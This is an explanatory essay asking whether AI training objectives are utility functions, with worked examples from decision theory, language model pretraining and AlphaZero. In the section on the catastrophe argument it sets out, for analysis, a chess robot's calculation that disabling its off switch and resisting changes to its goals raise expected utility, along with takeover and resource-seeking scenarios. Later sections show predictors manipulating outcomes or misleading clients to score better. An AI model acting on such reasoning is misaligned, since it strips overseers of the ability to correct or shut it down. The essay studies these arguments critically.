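# Are the training objectives of AI systems utility functions, and what follows for arguments about catastrophe?

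## Utility functions, training objectives and the argument that joins them

In decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected number. In machine learning, a training objective is the quantity that a training procedure is meant to raise or lower by adjusting a network's parameters. Both reduce a complicated situation to one number, and people talk about maximising both.

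An influential argument about artificial intelligence uses the decision-theoretic notion of a utility function. Its proponents hold that a sufficiently powerful AI will maximise some utility function, that this function will not match what humans value, and that humans will lose control as a result. Companies build AI systems by training them on an objective, which can seem to be the utility function in the argument. Critics say that this confuses two different things and that the argument therefore fails. Whether they are right depends on what a utility function is, what training does, and which steps of the argument require the training objective to be the system's utility function.

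### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Decision theory starts from preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats as a comparative attitude. An agent that prefers one option to another takes it to be more desirable or more choiceworthy. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that it finds A at least as good as B. The options include outcomes (ways that things could turn out) and gambles, also called lotteries, which attach a probability to each of several outcomes. If L and M are gambles, the gamble pL + (1 − p)M yields L with probability p and M otherwise.

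In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about agents whose preferences over gambles meet certain conditions, or axioms. The standard modern statement has four. For all gambles L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles. Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: the comparisons chain together. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
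- Continuity: a gamble that sits between two others in preference has an exact match among the mixtures of those two. If L ≽ M ≽ N, then some probability p makes pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. For any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

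L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that L gives to the outcomes x₁ to xₙ. The quantity EU is the expected utility of the gamble, and u is the agent's utility function.

Philosophers dispute the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is not obvious that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. But if "preference" just means choice behaviour, completeness holds automatically, because the agent always ends up choosing something. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with circular preferences accepts one by one until it is back where it began, but with less money.

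Now take an agent that prefers outcome A to B and B to C. So far only the order is fixed, and the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent it as well as 100, 2, 1 do. To find the distances, an observer offers the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, and varies the odds until the agent is indifferent. Suppose that happens at a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Set the ends of the scale at u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Indifference then requires

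u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Frank Ramsey had suggested this way of measuring utility in 1926, before von Neumann and Morgenstern. It is useful because an observer can use the three numbers to predict how the agent will choose between gambles it has not yet been offered. For example, an agent that obeys the axioms will choose a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C (expected utility 0.60) over an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of C (expected utility 0.56).

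The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends was arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 10 and adding 5 gives A 15, B 12 and C 5. B still has the same expected utility as its gamble, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. The two gambles just described now have expected utilities of 10.6 and 11 rather than 0.56 and 0.60, so the agent makes the same choice. The functions u and a·u + b represent the same preferences whenever a is positive. Therefore u(C) = 0 does not mean that C is worthless, and nobody can compare one agent's 0.7 with another's without further assumptions.

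Other changes do matter, including some that keep the outcomes in the same order. Squaring the original numbers lowers B to 0.49 and leaves A and C at 1 and 0. The agent now prefers a 60% chance of A, with C otherwise, to getting B for certain. With the original numbers it would have turned that gamble down, because 0.6 is less than 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. A utility function records the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between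 them.

### Three things called a utility function

If an agent obeys the axioms, u exists, but this doesn't imply that anything inside the agent computes u. Much of the confusion on this point arises because writers on AI use "utility function" for at least three different things.

Sometimes they mean a function that the system computes and consults. A program for the umbrella problem could store the numbers 5, 0 and 10, combine them with the weather forecast, and recommend whichever act has the higher total. An engineer can point to the utility function in the code, and changing the stored 0 to a 4 changes what the program recommends at a 60% chance of rain.

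Sometimes they mean an as-if utility function, which an observer fits to the system's choices. Suppose a rival umbrella program contains a single rule: take the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 50%. It stores no values for outcomes, but the utilities 5, 0 and 10 fit it perfectly, since they make taking the umbrella better than leaving it exactly when rain is more likely than not. The two programs agree at every forecast, but they must be updated differently when somebody buys a lighter umbrella. In the program that stores utilities, an engineer raises the 5 and the threshold changes automatically, while the rule stays at 50% until someone rewrites it.

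The function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is of this fitted kind. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* classes it as a "decision utility", meaning a way to characterise how an agent decides. Several philosophers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, point out that an agent can be representable by a utility function without having one. They add that an agent whose choices fit expected utility theory also fits other descriptions, in which it holds incoherent beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. The choices alone therefore cannot settle which description is right.

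The remaining use of the term is for what a designer or user wants. Grace (2022), writing for the research project AI Impacts, uses it this way in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), when she considers a user who "can't specify their own utility function well". Such a function belongs to a person. It may never appear in any machine, and quite possibly nobody has written it down.

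A training objective is not by definition any of these. Designers choose it, usually as a measurable stand-in for what they want. Whether the trained system computes the objective, or even behaves as though it ranked outcomes by it, is an empirical question about that system.

### What training does to a network

A neural network is a large formula. It takes in numbers that encode a text, an image or a board position, and it outputs numbers that engineers read as a word, a label or a move. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that determine which output each input produces. Large networks have billions of parameters, and an automated training procedure sets their values.

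The smallest possible network has one parameter, w, and the formula "output = w × input". Suppose the designer wants an output of 6 for an input of 2, and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. If the loss is the square of the error, it starts at 16. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if w increased slightly. Here the slope is −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. Gradient descent then changes w by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps take w towards 3.

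With a real network the procedure calculates a slope for every parameter and moves them all at once, over and over, on batches of examples. In symbols, each step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size.

In the toy case, training produces the rule "multiply by 3". The rule contains neither the target of 6 nor the squared error. Someone who had only the rule could not tell whether the designer had used the square of the error or its absolute value, since both lead to a w of 3. A large network can hold far more than a multiplication, and it might come to represent its own training objective, but gradient descent does not automatically create that representation.

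Designers use reinforcement learning for tasks where they have no correct answer to show the system. The system acts, and a person or a program scores what it did with a number called the reward. The training procedure uses the reward to make such behaviour more or less likely. Researchers call the trained network a policy when they think of it as a rule that maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. For example, a policy might at first turn left at a junction half the time, with a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. After a run in which the policy turned left, the procedure adjusts the parameters so that left becomes more probable, perhaps 55%. After many runs the policy turns left almost always, and it will continue to do so if engineers then remove the reward.

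*Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 summer-school talk on joint work with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse, argues that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. In the standard arrangement, the policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, which only shapes the policy between actions. The essay's inference seems hasty. People pursue many things they never observe directly, and a policy could in principle represent its reward and choose actions to obtain it. The essay leaves room for this, and it limits the point about timing to standard reinforcement learning. Some programs do use their objective to calculate each choice.

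*Utility ≠ Reward* also distinguishes what a system is *optimised for* from what it is *optimising for*. A system is optimised for whatever a designer or selection process chose it to do well, and it is optimising for whatever the system itself steers towards. A bottle cap is heavily optimised for sealing bottles but doesn't steer towards anything. Natural selection optimised humans for replication, but humans pursue goals such as starting a family or leaving a legacy. According to the essay, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular if people cared about replication as such.

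The bottle cap and the human show that even if training optimised a system for X, the system may not be optimising for X itself. They do not show that any particular network lacks the goal its reward suggests, and the author acknowledges having no good method for finding out. A trained system's learned goal is whatever it steers towards, if anything. A system is goal-directed when it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, across varied situations. The author uses "utility" loosely for such a goal and explicitly does not claim that trained agents must be expected utility maximisers. The essay's title therefore distinguishes reward from learned goals, not from utility functions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

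### The argument for catastrophe

The classic texts date from between 2008 and 2016. Put together, they give an argument with four steps:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI will maximise the expectation of some utility function.
2. That function will differ from human values, unless the builders manage something very difficult.
3. For almost any utility function, gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and keeping the function unaltered will raise its expected value.
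4. The AI will therefore do these things, against human resistance if necessary, and if it is capable enough, humans will lose control.

No single author states the argument in quite this form. Its first step comes mainly from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) predicts that self-improving systems of any design will clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short talk on that paper, gives the reasoning. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal is and whether the system was built with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. If such a system can alter its own software, a careless alteration might change its goals and spoil its whole future by its present standards. It therefore has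 reason to work out what its goals are. When goals conflict, as they do for a robot meant to play both chess and checkers, the system needs weights to trade them off, and a utility function supplies those weights.

The usual source for the next step is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends the orthogonality thesis that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means–end reasoning. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it cannot by itself show that an AI's values *will* differ from ours. Bostrom adds that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. Grace, who sets out the case to look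 for holes in it, lists two further reasons to expect a difference: nobody has a usable way to direct a machine toward human goals, and there are theoretical grounds to expect that machine learning will generally produce goals other than the ones trained for.

Omohundro's chess robot, whose utility is the number of chess games it wins, illustrates the third step. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, that there is a 10% chance its operators will switch it off before it wins any of them, and that disabling the switch would take time in which it could have won 50 games. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000, and disabling it has an expected utility of 9,950. A robot maximising expected utility would therefore disable the switch, even if it neither feared death nor disliked its operators. Similar calculations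 favour copying itself onto other machines and taking resources. The results would change if the utility function also gave enough weight to the operators' wishes, and Omohundro describes his "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

The same reasoning applies to changes to the utility function itself. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to add checkers to its utility function because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer a partial change of goals to being destroyed.

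Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, stable goals and resources, help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis may apply even to modest goals. An expected utility maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, if it had no better use for those resources. Agents can also come into conflict when their goals are compatible. In one of Grace's examples, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people are rivals if either project might run out of energy.

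Bostrom supports the last step by noting that humans might threaten such an agent and, even if they don't, are made of matter it could use. A superintelligence whose goal is to calculate pi could cooperate with its makers while that yields more decimals, then turn on them once it expects more decimals without them. The step also needs a premise about AI's power. Grace distinguishes a rapid version, in which superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly, from a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate more and more of the world's resources and influence.

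Bostrom states nearly all of this in terms of final goals, and uses the phrase "utility function" only in a passing remark about the resources needed to store one. Omohundro, in contrast, makes the utility function central. This difference affects how much of the argument would still hold without its opening step as written.

### Two supports for the opening step

One argument that a powerful AI will maximise a utility function is that its makers trained it to maximise something. In its strong form, the argument holds that the training objective is the system's utility function. In a weaker form, it holds that training tends to produce a system with *some* utility function, perhaps a distorted version of the objective. In an early example of the weaker form, engineers train an AI to make humans smile, and it may acquire a utility function that could be satisfied by tiling the solar system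 with tiny smiley faces. Grace reports a still weaker claim, that training may produce goal-directed systems without anyone intending it. Omohundro's argument does not depend on training, since he is largely unconcerned with how a system came to be.

The other answer is based on competence. A coherence argument is an argument that an agent will accept avoidable losses if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. Omohundro argues that any agent must behave as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function, or others can exploit it, leaving it with fewer resources and no gain by its own values. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. He argues that in markets and natural selection, agents are harmed only by weaknesses that competitors have already found, whereas a self-improving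 AI would look for every possible weakness in itself and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on the same idea. In *AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) puts the heading "Coherent decisions imply a utility function" under the title "Agents and their utility functions". In his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he adds that a machine far more intelligent than humans might still make circular choices where avoiding them is too hard to compute. Humans would not be able to see these, so from their position it may make sense to treat the machine as if it had a coherent preference ordering.

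Both writers say "as if", so this is an argument for a fitted utility function. Omohundro goes further and argues that the machine will represent the function explicitly, and for that he relies on the separate point about self-modification. Bostrom is more skeptical of the approach. He doubts that the threat of losing money to a clever bookmaker gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs.

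Grace also mentions economic demand for systems that pursue an objective without supervision. This demand is a reason to expect goal-directed AI, but not obviously a reason to expect AI with a utility function.

### Four questions to ask of any system

AI systems differ a great deal in how their objectives relate to what they do. These differences are easy to miss because the word "objective" is used in every case, but four questions make them clear.

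1. What does the objective rank? Omohundro's chess robot might have an internal register that counts its wins. A function that ranks states of the world by games won favours playing chess, while one that ranks them by the size of the register favours adding to the register and skipping the chess. Other objectives rank single words, or single answers, and not states of the world at all.

2. Who holds it? The candidates are the designer, the training procedure, an observer who fits it to behaviour, and the system itself. An argument about what an AI will do to avoid shutdown needs the AI to be the holder, or at least to act as if it were.

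3. Does the system consult it when it acts? The umbrella program with stored utilities does. The network that learned to multiply by 3 does not, although its loss explains why it multiplies by 3.

4. Which changes to its numbers make no difference? For a utility function, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant change nothing. Training objectives follow other rules. Doubling the loss in the one-parameter example would have moved w from 1 to 2.6 in the opening step instead of to 1.8, unless the designer also halved the step size. Rewards can be more sensitive still. Take a game that pays 1 for the move that reaches the finish and 0 for every other move, and add 1 to the reward for each move. A policy that wanders about for a hundred moves without finishing now collects 100, and one that finishes in ten collects 11. Adding 1 to the total for each whole game would have left the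 order alone.

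## A language model trained to predict text

Engineers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. They call this phase pretraining and the resulting network a base model. Companies usually train a base model further, using human preferences and rewards, before they release it as a chat assistant. The base model is trained on only one loss, so it is the simplest system to apply the four questions to.

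At each position in the text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "The patient made a full recovery" and the network, given the first five words, puts a probability of 0.8 on "recovery". The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. With a probability of 0.9 it would have been 0.105, and with 0.01 it would have been 4.605. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the total is

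L(θ) = −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})].

This is the cross-entropy loss. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the whole text. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it makes the actual text more probable. The last stage of the network turns the tokens' raw scores into probabilities. In the example, gradient descent pushes the raw score of "recovery" up in proportion to the missing 0.2, and every other token's score down in proportion to its probability.

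### What the loss ranks

The cross-entropy loss ranks predictions about text that already exists, and it does not rank a patient's recovery above the patient's death. If the patient recovers in a document, the loss is lower for a network that gave recovery a probability of 0.9 than for one that gave it 0.8, and if the patient dies, the loss is lower for the network that gave death the higher probability.

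Designers choose the loss, and the training procedure calculates it. The network receives the earlier tokens and outputs probabilities for the next one. The procedure then looks up the actual next token and uses it to calculate the loss, which is never an input to the network. When someone later uses the finished model to write something new, there is no next token to look up, so there is no loss.

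Changes to the loss that don't affect training show most clearly how it differs from a utility function. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 from the loss whenever the next token in the text is "recovery". The total falls by the same amount whatever the network predicts, so every slope stays the same and training produces exactly the same network. By contrast, adding 100 to an agent's utility for every outcome in which a patient recovers may make the agent behave very differently, if it can affect whether patients recover.

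### The forecaster and the network

There is still a reasonable case for calling this loss a utility function. A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a number based on the forecast and the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that the logarithmic score, ln p, is the negative of the loss used to train large language models, and that it is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster maximizes their expected score only by reporting what they believe.

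For example, take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. A report of r has an expected loss of −0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r). Honestly reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.611, while reporting 90% gives 0.765 and reporting 50% gives 0.693. Setting the slope to zero shows that the only minimum is at r = 0.7. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describe the score as the "reward or utility" of making a forecast when a given outcome occurs. That description is right for this forecaster, because the outcomes are pairs of a report and an event, the score is the utility function u, and the forecaster picks the report with the highest expected score.

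Nothing in the language model chooses which probability to report. The propriety of a scoring rule concerns only which report has the best expected score. Gradient descent can bring a network to that report by adjusting the parameters that gave too little probability to the text that came next. The trained network may then output 70% because of patterns it learned from similar sentences, without comparing the scores that 60% or 80% would earn.

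The network might make such comparisons, though. Nobody knows what a pretrained model does internally, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several possibilities. The model could be a loose collection of heuristics, a generative model of the world, an agent minimising its own cross-entropy loss, or an agent maximising its long-run predictive accuracy. All of these could reach a low loss on the same text, so we can't tell from the loss which one a model is.

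Some people think the search for an inner agent is misguided. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, an essay whose title is a deliberately dry name for neural network research, treats deep learning as curve fitting. A line fitted by minimising squared error does not contain that loss, any more than the rule "multiply by 3" did. The loss determines how the fitted line depends on the data, but it does not determine a line without data. For example, fitting a single number to the values 1, 2 and 9 gives 4 under squared error and 2 under absolute error, but neither loss would give those numbers for all data. On this view, a language model is a very flexible curve fitted to the next token of internet text. The essay also questions why anyone would want a network to contain a copy of its loss.

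The essay also concedes that functions are general enough to include agents, so a fitted function could implement one. This is a large concession because every neural network is a fitted function, including those that plan, so calling a network a fitted function leaves open what kind of function training has found. The author guesses that dangerous agents are more likely to come from people who build them on purpose, with networks as components.

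### Why the logarithm?

If the loss were the model's utility function, choosing a loss would mean choosing what the model values. Engineers choose the loss partly for convenience. Two forecasters might assign probabilities to three events that all then happen, with one giving 0.4 to each and the other giving 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01.

| Forecasts | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.75 | 1.08 |
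| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 4.63 | 0.98 |

The cautious forecaster does better on log loss, because the bold forecaster's single bad miss has a loss of 4.61. On squared error that miss has a loss of only 0.98, and the bold forecaster does better. Both rules are strictly proper, so forecasting the true probabilities minimises expected loss under either one. But they weight errors differently, so as utility functions over forecasts they would represent different preferences.

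Language models use the logarithm mostly because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of what actually occurred. Squared error over whole texts would need the probability of every text that might have occurred instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. Shao and colleagues cite a proof that any rule that is both proper and local is equivalent to the logarithm. (The equivalence allows an arbitrary extra amount for each outcome, like the 100 for "recovery".)

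They avoid the difficulty by scoring one token at a time, so the number of options is only the size of the vocabulary. They trained translation and summarisation models this way on two other proper rules, the Brier score (a form of squared error) and the spherical score. They also used these rules to instruction-tune two LLaMA models, which are open language models. They report that changing the loss while keeping the other settings the same can substantially improve the text a model produces. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) also uses another strictly proper rule, because its model works in a continuous domain where the likelihood is intractable.

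Proper rules also differ in how strongly they correct an error. One of Shao and colleagues' examples has 100 possible labels, and the ideal forecast puts about 90% on one label and 0.1% on each of the others. A network that puts 100% on that label gets an infinitely bad log score. But its Brier score is 0.802, compared with 0.812 for the ideal forecast, and its spherical score is 0.9010, compared with 0.9011. Training on the spherical score would barely correct this network, even though the rule is strictly proper.

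### Lowering the loss by changing the world

An agent that valued accurate prediction could improve its forecasts or make the world easier to forecast. Pretraining on fixed text rewards only better forecasts. The text exists before training starts, and at each position the network receives the real preceding tokens, whatever it predicted for them. A prediction therefore cannot alter the token it is scored against or any later one.

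Hubinger and colleagues call this property myopia and build on it. A myopic predictor makes each output the best prediction available and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier. They infer that a pure predictor would never "turn the world into a supercomputer to use for making good predictions", unless it was predicting an agent that would. But myopia is part of what they mean by a pure predictor, and they treat the chance of getting one as a separate question. An agent that cared about long-run accuracy could behave just like a myopic predictor on fixed text, because its outputs cannot change the text it has to predict later.

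One objection is that real data are not always fixed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes performative prediction as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. For instance, customers may change their finances to suit a bank's model of credit risk, which then stops working. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern, who later developed the utility theorem with John von Neumann, had already argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

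Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts come out exactly right once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log score, their expected losses are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.325. A forecast that leaves the bank probably safe therefore scores the same as one that leaves it probably doomed, and both beat the honest but uncertain 60%. The report with the lowest expected loss, 0.252, is about 97%, which raises the chance of a run to about 94%. An AI that chose its reports for their expected score would exaggerate the risk and wreck the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the score-maximising report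 is almost never honest when forecasts influence outcomes.

Whether training produces such an AI depends on how training handles the forecast's influence on the outcome. Suppose the newspaper only refits its forecast to the frequency of runs it observes. A forecast of 70% makes the real chance of a run 71.8%, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts climb until they settle at 90%. If the first forecast is 50%, they fall to 10%. No step compares the scores of possible reports, and the result is an honest forecast whose value depends on the starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues find the same for several realistic procedures, including repeated gradient descent, which end at or near forecasts that are accurate once made. The bank can still fail when the forecast is accurate, so accuracy is not enough to make a forecast benign. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social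 Events* adds that performative forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes even if nobody trains it through its effects on them. The model might learn to search over possible predictions and choose among them by expected score. Selection outside gradient descent, such as competition between companies, might favour models whose predictions are self-fulfilling. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it can influence events. Developers might also train the model with some method other than gradient-based updates.

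Hudson also describes how such steering could work through advice. Suppose a client wants to raise the chance of a good result, which is 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B. An honest predictor has an expected loss of 0.693, because the client takes plan A and a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. If the predictor falsely gives plan A a 20% chance, the client takes plan B, and the expected loss falls to 0.562. The false forecast is never tested, because the client doesn't try plan A. Hudson proposes making two or more predictors compete by scoring each one relative to the others. Steering the client to a more predictable plan then improves every predictor's score equally, so none of them gains an advantage.

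Language models influence later training data because their output ends up on the web. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think that text about earlier chatbots already affects how newer ones behave. But this output affects the training of later models, and pretraining doesn't update the earlier model in response. Unless one of Hudson's other routes applies, it seems more natural to me to expect drift, as with the refitted bank forecast, than deliberate steering.

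### Imitating agents without being one

Human text is full of people pursuing goals, and a good predictor of it has to predict their behavior. To generate text, software draws a token from the base model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the result back into the model. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, give an example from a base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story well requires some model of what each character wants and believes.

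According to the simulator view, which emerged in 2022, the goals belong to the characters, not the network. The network is like the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite aims but have none of those aims themselves. Hubinger and colleagues endorse a related claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model trained to predict can imitate agents with any objective, at any skill level up to its own. But they doubt that a capable model simulates only one author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so the model also needs some representation of the wider world.

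In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models imitate the users of websites and chatbots. The prompt for imitating a Reddit user contains the discussion so far and ends with that user's name, with no instructions. For some simulated chatbot users, the prompt also lists the user's goals. Rewriting that list gives the character new goals without changing the network's parameters.

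Marks and colleagues also report a more direct test. They gave models a text in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and had them predict how the coin landed. One task was among those that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the finished assistant, likes most, and the other was among those it likes least, such as planning to poison a city's water supply. Across 50 versions, the assistant's network gave clearly higher probabilities to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically stayed around 50%. This is some evidence that the base model does not skew its predictions towards outcomes it prefers. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used the assistant's preferences, and a base model with different preferences could also have stayed around 50%.

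Comparing language models with brains raises a further difficulty for the simulator view. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* matches the view's terms one by one with those of predictive processing, a theory on which brains work by minimising prediction error. If that theory is right, a system shaped by minimising prediction error can still have goals, as animals do. However, animals can also reduce their errors by acting on the world, which a network has no opportunity to learn from pretraining on fixed text.

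Even if the simulator view is correct, an imitated agent can still act. Words that would only describe a bank transfer in a story move money if software passes them to a banking system as commands, whether or not the network has any stake in the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a model of the world is evidence of goal-directed autonomy only if an agent "closes the loop" through it, by acting and responding to what happens.

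*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model in such a loop, as an agent moving through small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. But objects that looked like goals and had no use in the task also systematically influenced its behaviour. The paper's conjecture is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully suppress this association. An agent that chose actions only for their effect on the stated goal would have ignored the useless objects. Because the model was running as an agent, the results are not direct evidence about a bare predictor.

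Hubinger and colleagues think the main danger lies in which character the model imitates. A model that predicts text from a future internet may have to predict the output of other AIs, some of them malign, and nobody should trust a model that is imitating a malign AI as well as it can. Omohundro's reasons why an AI would resist shutdown would apply to such a character if it had lasting goals and some means of acting on them. They would apply because of the character's goals, which depend on the prompt and the training text, and not because of the cross-entropy loss function, which is the same whether the model is imitating a saboteur or a nurse.

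## A game-playing program that plans with its objective

AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It is still the clearest case of a program whose training objective comes close to being its utility function. Its designers scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the program uses this scale both in training and when it chooses a move, whereas a base language model never calculates its loss while it writes.

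*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, trained for nine hours, and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

### How the search picks a move

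AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what is worth considering. It also outputs a number v between −1 and 1, its estimate of the game's result from that position. The search then runs many short simulations, each of which goes like this:

1. From the current position, the program follows moves that it has already examined. It favours moves with a high average value so far, a high probability from the network, and few earlier visits.
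2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value. If the game is over there, the rules supply the actual result instead.
3. The program adds that number to the running average of every move on the path, counting what is good for the opponent as bad for itself.

After enough simulations (800 per move during training), the program plays the move it has visited most often. During training, it instead picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits, which gives it more varied games to learn from.

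Suppose the first three simulations through a move end in positions worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.3. If a fourth simulation ends in checkmate, worth −1, the average falls to −0.025 and later simulations mostly try other moves. The program therefore chooses moves for their predicted effect on the result.

Training improves those predictions. When a game of self-play ends with result z, gradient descent adjusts the network to lower

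(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second is the cross-entropy loss again, with πₐ, the share of the search's visits that went to move a, in place of the actual next token. The third keeps the parameters small. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the process reinforces itself because the search makes new games slightly better than the stored games the network has been learning from, and the new games gradually replace the stored ones.

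AlphaZero has both a loss and a reward, but only the reward resembles a utility function. The reward z ranks finished games, and AlphaZero searches for moves that raise the expected value of z. The loss ranks predictions, as a language model's loss does.

### Changing what a draw is worth

Suppose the program is choosing between two moves whose prospects are as follows (the figures are invented).

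| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is 0 | Value if a draw is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| b | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.44 |

With the usual scores, move a is better. If a draw is worth 0.4, move b is better, by 0.44 to 0.34. Both scales rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they represent different preferences between gambles. On the first scale, a certain draw is as good as an even chance of winning or losing. On the second, it is as good as a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament might have preferences like those on the second scale.

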